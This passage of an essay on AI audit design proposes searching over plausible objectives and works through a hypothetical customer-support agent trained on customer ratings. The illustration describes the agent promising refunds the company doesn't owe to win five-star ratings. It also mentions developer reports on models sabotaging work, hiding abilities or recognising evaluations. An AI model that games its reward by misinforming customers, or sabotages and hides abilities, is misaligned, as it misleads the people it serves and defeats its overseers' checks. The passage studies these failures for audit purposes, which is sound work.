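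The case for starting from the harm is strong, but Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative, and they are concerned with attacks and technical faults, not disputes about objectives. Developers' assessments also tend to leave out such disputes. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, including the possibility that models sabotage work or hide their abilities, and it lists undetected evaluation awareness among its limitations. Nearly everyone would condemn the misaligned behaviour it covers. A search over objectives would add behaviour that the developer considers a success but other people reasonably consider a failure.

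An audit agreement should name the person who must respond to the results, set a deadline, and require that person either to fix any failure the audit finds or to explain publicly why the company accepts it. Anthropic published its account of the hacking incident alongside AISI's independent one, so outsiders could compare them. That is a good precedent, but publishing an account doesn't commit anyone to a change.

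### Illustration: a customer-support agent

Suppose a phone company has trained a support agent on the ratings that customers give right after a chat. The agent is in a pilot. The auditor records its model version, its instructions and the tools it can use, and asks managers, support staff and customers what they want from it. They give her five objectives:

- Customers give a high rating.
- Customers don't have to get in touch again within a week.
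- Customers learn correctly what refund the company owes them.
- Difficult cases reach a person quickly.
- Few customers manage to cancel.

An objective counts as plausible if members of at least two of the three groups think someone could reasonably hold it. The last one came from the sales department and only managers defend it, so she drops it. Regret above 0.10 counts as failure. The comparators are the previous version of the agent, the same model with an instruction to check the refund rules before promising anything, and a model from another developer. The company assigns customers with billing questions to the four agents at random, 400 to each. The scores are the shares of conversations that meet each objective:

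| Objective | Trained agent | Previous version | New instructions | Other model | Regret of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0 |
| No second contact | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Correct refund information | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Difficult cases reach a person | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

The witness objective is correct refund information, which a program can check against the company's rules. The transcripts show that the agent fails because it often promises refunds the company doesn't owe, and customers give it five stars before they find out.

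The auditor then collects 1,000 fresh conversations for the trained agent and 1,000 for the version with new instructions. The trained agent scores 0.73 and the other version scores 0.87, so the regret falls from 0.18 to 0.14. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.11 to 0.17, which is still above the threshold. The customers are real and their questions are ordinary, so little in the conversations indicates a test. The panel reviews the witness mixed in with the objectives on which the agent passed, and all three groups call the witness reasonable.

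The head of customer service has agreed to respond within 30 days. The version with new instructions has a regret of 0.06 on ratings, 0.02 on difficult cases and none on the other two objectives, so it passes against these comparators. The company switches to it and accepts slightly lower ratings. Training the next version on ratings alone could bring back the false promises, so the company also adds the refund check to the training reward and schedules another audit for when that version is ready.
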